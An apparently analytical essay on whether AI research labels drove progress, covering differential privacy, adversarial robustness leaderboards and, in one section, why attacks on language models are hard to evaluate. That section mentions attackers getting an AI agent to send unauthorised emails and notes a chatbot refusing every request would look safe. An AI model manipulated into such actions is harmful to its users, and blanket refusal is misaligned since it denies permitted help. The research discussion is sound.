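Privacy appears on most pillar lists, and one part of it has an exact definition. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It applies to analyses that add random noise to their results. Let M be such an analysis, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

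P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so the result reveals little about that person.

A survey technique from the 1960s shows how this works. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat says "yes" 75% of the time and an honest person 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure that a person who said "yes" is a cheat, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who cheated. If 30% of people have cheated, about 40% will say "yes" (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3).

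Now suppose the researcher asks everyone again, and they flip new coins. A cheat says "yes" both times with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%, and an honest person does so with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. The ratio is now 9, so ε is ln 9, or about 2.2, twice the original loss. In general, two analyses with losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, because the probabilities multiply and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

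Later researchers improved on this rule. Adding the losses from 100 analyses with a loss of 0.1 each gives a total of 10. In 2010 Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a tighter limit, which gives about 6.3 if people accept a one-in-a-million allowance for the guarantee to fail. In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues found a better way to track the loss while training a neural network. In one of their examples, the older theorem gave a loss of 9.34 and theirs gave 1.26 for the same training. The lower figure is clearly an improvement because both are upper limits on the same quantity. The US Census Bureau then used differential privacy to protect the results of the 2020 census.

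The definition doesn't set a limit on acceptable loss or cover whether an organisation should have collected the data at all, which most people also consider part of privacy. So researchers made cumulative progress on a narrower problem than the pillar's name suggests.

### Adversarial robustness

Research on adversarial attacks also had a precisely defined problem early on. Researchers stated a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may do. For small colour pictures, the usual threat model lets the attacker change each pixel's colour values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures that it still classifies correctly under attack.

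Defining the problem exactly was not enough, because researchers often tested their own defences too leniently. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* set out principles for more rigorous tests in February 2019, two months before the EU's guidelines appeared. In 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched a common leaderboard, *RobustBench*. They explain that there were already more than 3,000 papers on the subject, but it was often unclear which defences worked.

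RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks. It generally leaves out defences that AutoAttack can't measure reliably, such as those that behave randomly. It also invites outsiders to submit tougher evaluations, in case developers tune their models to the test. DARPA planned a common test of this kind for explainable AI but then dropped it.

The table lists each year's best new CIFAR-10 model among those that researchers can download from RobustBench. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small images in ten classes.

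| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 91.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

An ordinary model on the same list scores 94.8% without an attack and 0% under attack. Accuracy under attack rose by 14 points in five years, and the newer models also did better on unaltered images, so developers were not just giving up ordinary accuracy to gain robustness.

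Progress seems to have stopped there. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on this leaderboard in July 2026, none newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 73.7% model first. Bunzel credits another model, MeanSparse, with 75.3%, but Croce and colleagues list it at 73.1%. By either figure, the best model gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack.

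The leaderboard's baselines were also incomplete. Bunzel complains that robustness papers rarely report how much a defence lowers ordinary accuracy. The average robust model on this test scores 12 points below the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5%, and 7.6 points below an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model is robust in the broader sense that NIST uses. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three that had been hardened against attacks got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Training against attacks helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but anyone who saw "robustness" on a leaderboard and expected the model to classify foggy pictures well would have committed the jingle fallacy.

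The exact problem turned out to have a flaw. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the 73.7% model, asked people to classify pictures that had fooled it. They estimate that people would also score only about 90% on the test, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer look like what their labels say. They want future threat models to rule out such pictures, and this flaw would be a good reason to change the definition.

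### Harder problems with language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) that the move to language models has made problems of this kind harder to define, solve and evaluate. A picture classifier fails when it gives the wrong class, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. There is also no natural equivalent of the limit on pixel changes, because any text might lead a chatbot to give a harmful answer.

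This makes evaluations less reliable. Researchers often have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when it's harmless. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a near-perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Researchers also have to check that the chatbot is still useful, since one that refuses every request would look perfectly safe. Companies may also update their models without notice, and then nobody can repeat the test on the same system.

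"Unlearning" originally meant removing one record so that the model would be indistinguishable from one that had never trained on it, and researchers found exact solutions. With language models, it often means removing a whole subject, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Nobody can say exactly where that subject ends. Differential privacy has a similar problem, because it requires a clear definition of one person's data, while text about a person may be copied and paraphrased all over the internet.

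Rando and colleagues' title overstates their argument. They accept that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but say that the worst cases have barely improved. They also mention tests in which researchers can measure directly whether an attacker got an AI agent to do something unauthorised, such as sending an email, although these tests are costly and rely on simulations. Some people reply that the field looks less tidy because it has finally moved from toy problems to real ones. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone compare two defences. For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend smaller problems that researchers can define exactly.

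### Labels or definitions?

The available cases suggest that labels did not drive progress. Research under the same label appears to have fared unevenly, and renaming a problem does not appear to have affected its results.

| What stayed the same | What varied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The name "unlearning" | Removing one record or a whole subject | Exact solutions for a record, but no agreed test for a subject |
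| The label "explainable AI" | Counterfactual explanations have a checkable goal, while LIME's purpose is less clear | Clearer improvements to counterfactual explanations |
| The formula for equalized odds | Four different names | Theorems hold under all four |
| The problem of adversarial attacks | Frameworks list it under robustness, security or safety | Researchers still compare scores on one leaderboard |

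These cases suggest that definitions mattered more to progress than labels did, but the common factor was an agreed way to tell whether one method had beaten another. An exact definition wasn't enough. Fairness researchers had a formula and a theorem in 2016, but they kept making misleading comparisons with postprocessing for seven years. Robustness researchers had their pixel limit for years before they had a reliable test. A formula for the goal wasn't always necessary either, since training on human preferences relied on people's comparisons instead.

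The cause may also run partly in the other direction, because some problems are easier to define than others. Counting how many pictures a model gets wrong is simple, but people disagree about what makes a procedure fair, and a formula would only hide the disagreement. Researchers might have made faster progress on privacy in statistics than on accountability even if nobody had defined either exactly. The unlearning example has the same weakness, since removing a subject is both vaguer and harder than removing a record.

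### Which came first?

A framework can't have caused work that came before it, so the dates rule out some explanations.

| Work | Date | Related label or agenda at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations in medical expert systems | 1970s | None |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | None |
| First postprocessing method for fairness | 2010 | None |
| *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, on adversarial attacks | 2013 | None in common use |
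| LIME | 2016 | "Explainable AI" existed, but hardly anyone used it |
| Equalized odds in machine learning | 2016 | FAT/ML, from 2014 |
| Training on human preferences with deep learning | 2017 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from 2016 |
| RobustBench | 2020 | The EU's guidelines, from 2019 |

Everything in the table except RobustBench came before the EU's guidelines, and RobustBench grew out of an earlier leaderboard for AutoAttack and years of complaints about weak tests. So the official pillar frameworks did not start any of this work, though they may have encouraged people to continue it.

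Workshops and research agendas could more plausibly have contributed to the progress, because some came before the research. Hardt co-organised FAT/ML two years before his paper on equalized odds, and Christiano and Amodei worked on the 2016 safety agenda before their 2017 paper on human preferences. In both cases, the same people promoted a label and then did the research. The label may have helped them find colleagues and readers, or they may have done the same work without it.

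### Other explanations

The effects of labels and funding are hard to separate because the two often arrive together. DARPA's programme gave explainable AI a name and money, so the growth that followed could be due to the name, the money or the wider demand for explanations. Rip and Voß describe a grey area in sustainability research, where some scientists relabelled existing projects just to qualify for grants. Such relabelling would increase the number of papers under a label without adding any research.

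Machine learning as a whole was also growing, and its tools improved every specialty that used them. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million pictures from image generators that did not exist when research on adversarial attacks began. They found that robustness depended on model size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated pictures. Some of the progress on RobustBench therefore came from better image generators and larger computing budgets.

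RobustBench's list gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from larger networks. The best model of 2019 used a network design called WideResNet-28-10, and by 2024 the best model with that design scored 67.7%, which was 8.2 points higher. That is more than half of the total improvement, so larger networks can't explain all of it, although more data and longer training contributed. Bartoldson and colleagues also matched the previous record with 20% less training computation. But they estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take 25,000 advanced chips about 3,000 years, so computing power alone won't solve the problem.

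Language models best explain much of the recent fragmentation. Researchers working under every label began studying these models' new failures before anyone had agreed on how to measure them. Adversarial machine learning kept its name, for example, but many of its researchers moved from images to chatbots, where they no longer had a limit on pixel changes or a single leaderboard. The slowdown on RobustBench may reflect this shift as much as the difficulty of the problem.

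### What the labels may still have done

A label can help research without improving any definition, by giving researchers a place to meet and funders a reason to pay them. The FAT/ML workshop led to a conference that gave model cards their first large audience. A paper proposing a form for documenting models might have struggled at a conference that mainly rewards higher accuracy. DARPA's programme also paid for far more user studies than individual teams would probably have run on ordinary grants.

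Such institutions can also keep researchers apart. Separate conferences for AI ethics gave researchers a place for interviews and audits, but gave safety researchers little reason to attend. The labels may have prolonged this division, but they probably did not create it, because the people who worried about superintelligence in 2001 and those who founded FAT/ML in 2014 started from different problems.

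Measuring these effects would require comparing similar research that did and did not benefit from a label. One could, for example, take projects that narrowly won a grant for "trustworthy AI" and projects that narrowly missed one, and check which produced methods that other researchers later used and improved. Counting papers that mention the label would not work, because grant winners would have a reason to mention it.

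What the labels achieved may last even if people stop using them. Rip and Voß expect an umbrella term to leave behind institutions that remain after the term falls out of use. The British and American AI safety institutes are an early example, since both still exist after dropping "safety" from their names.
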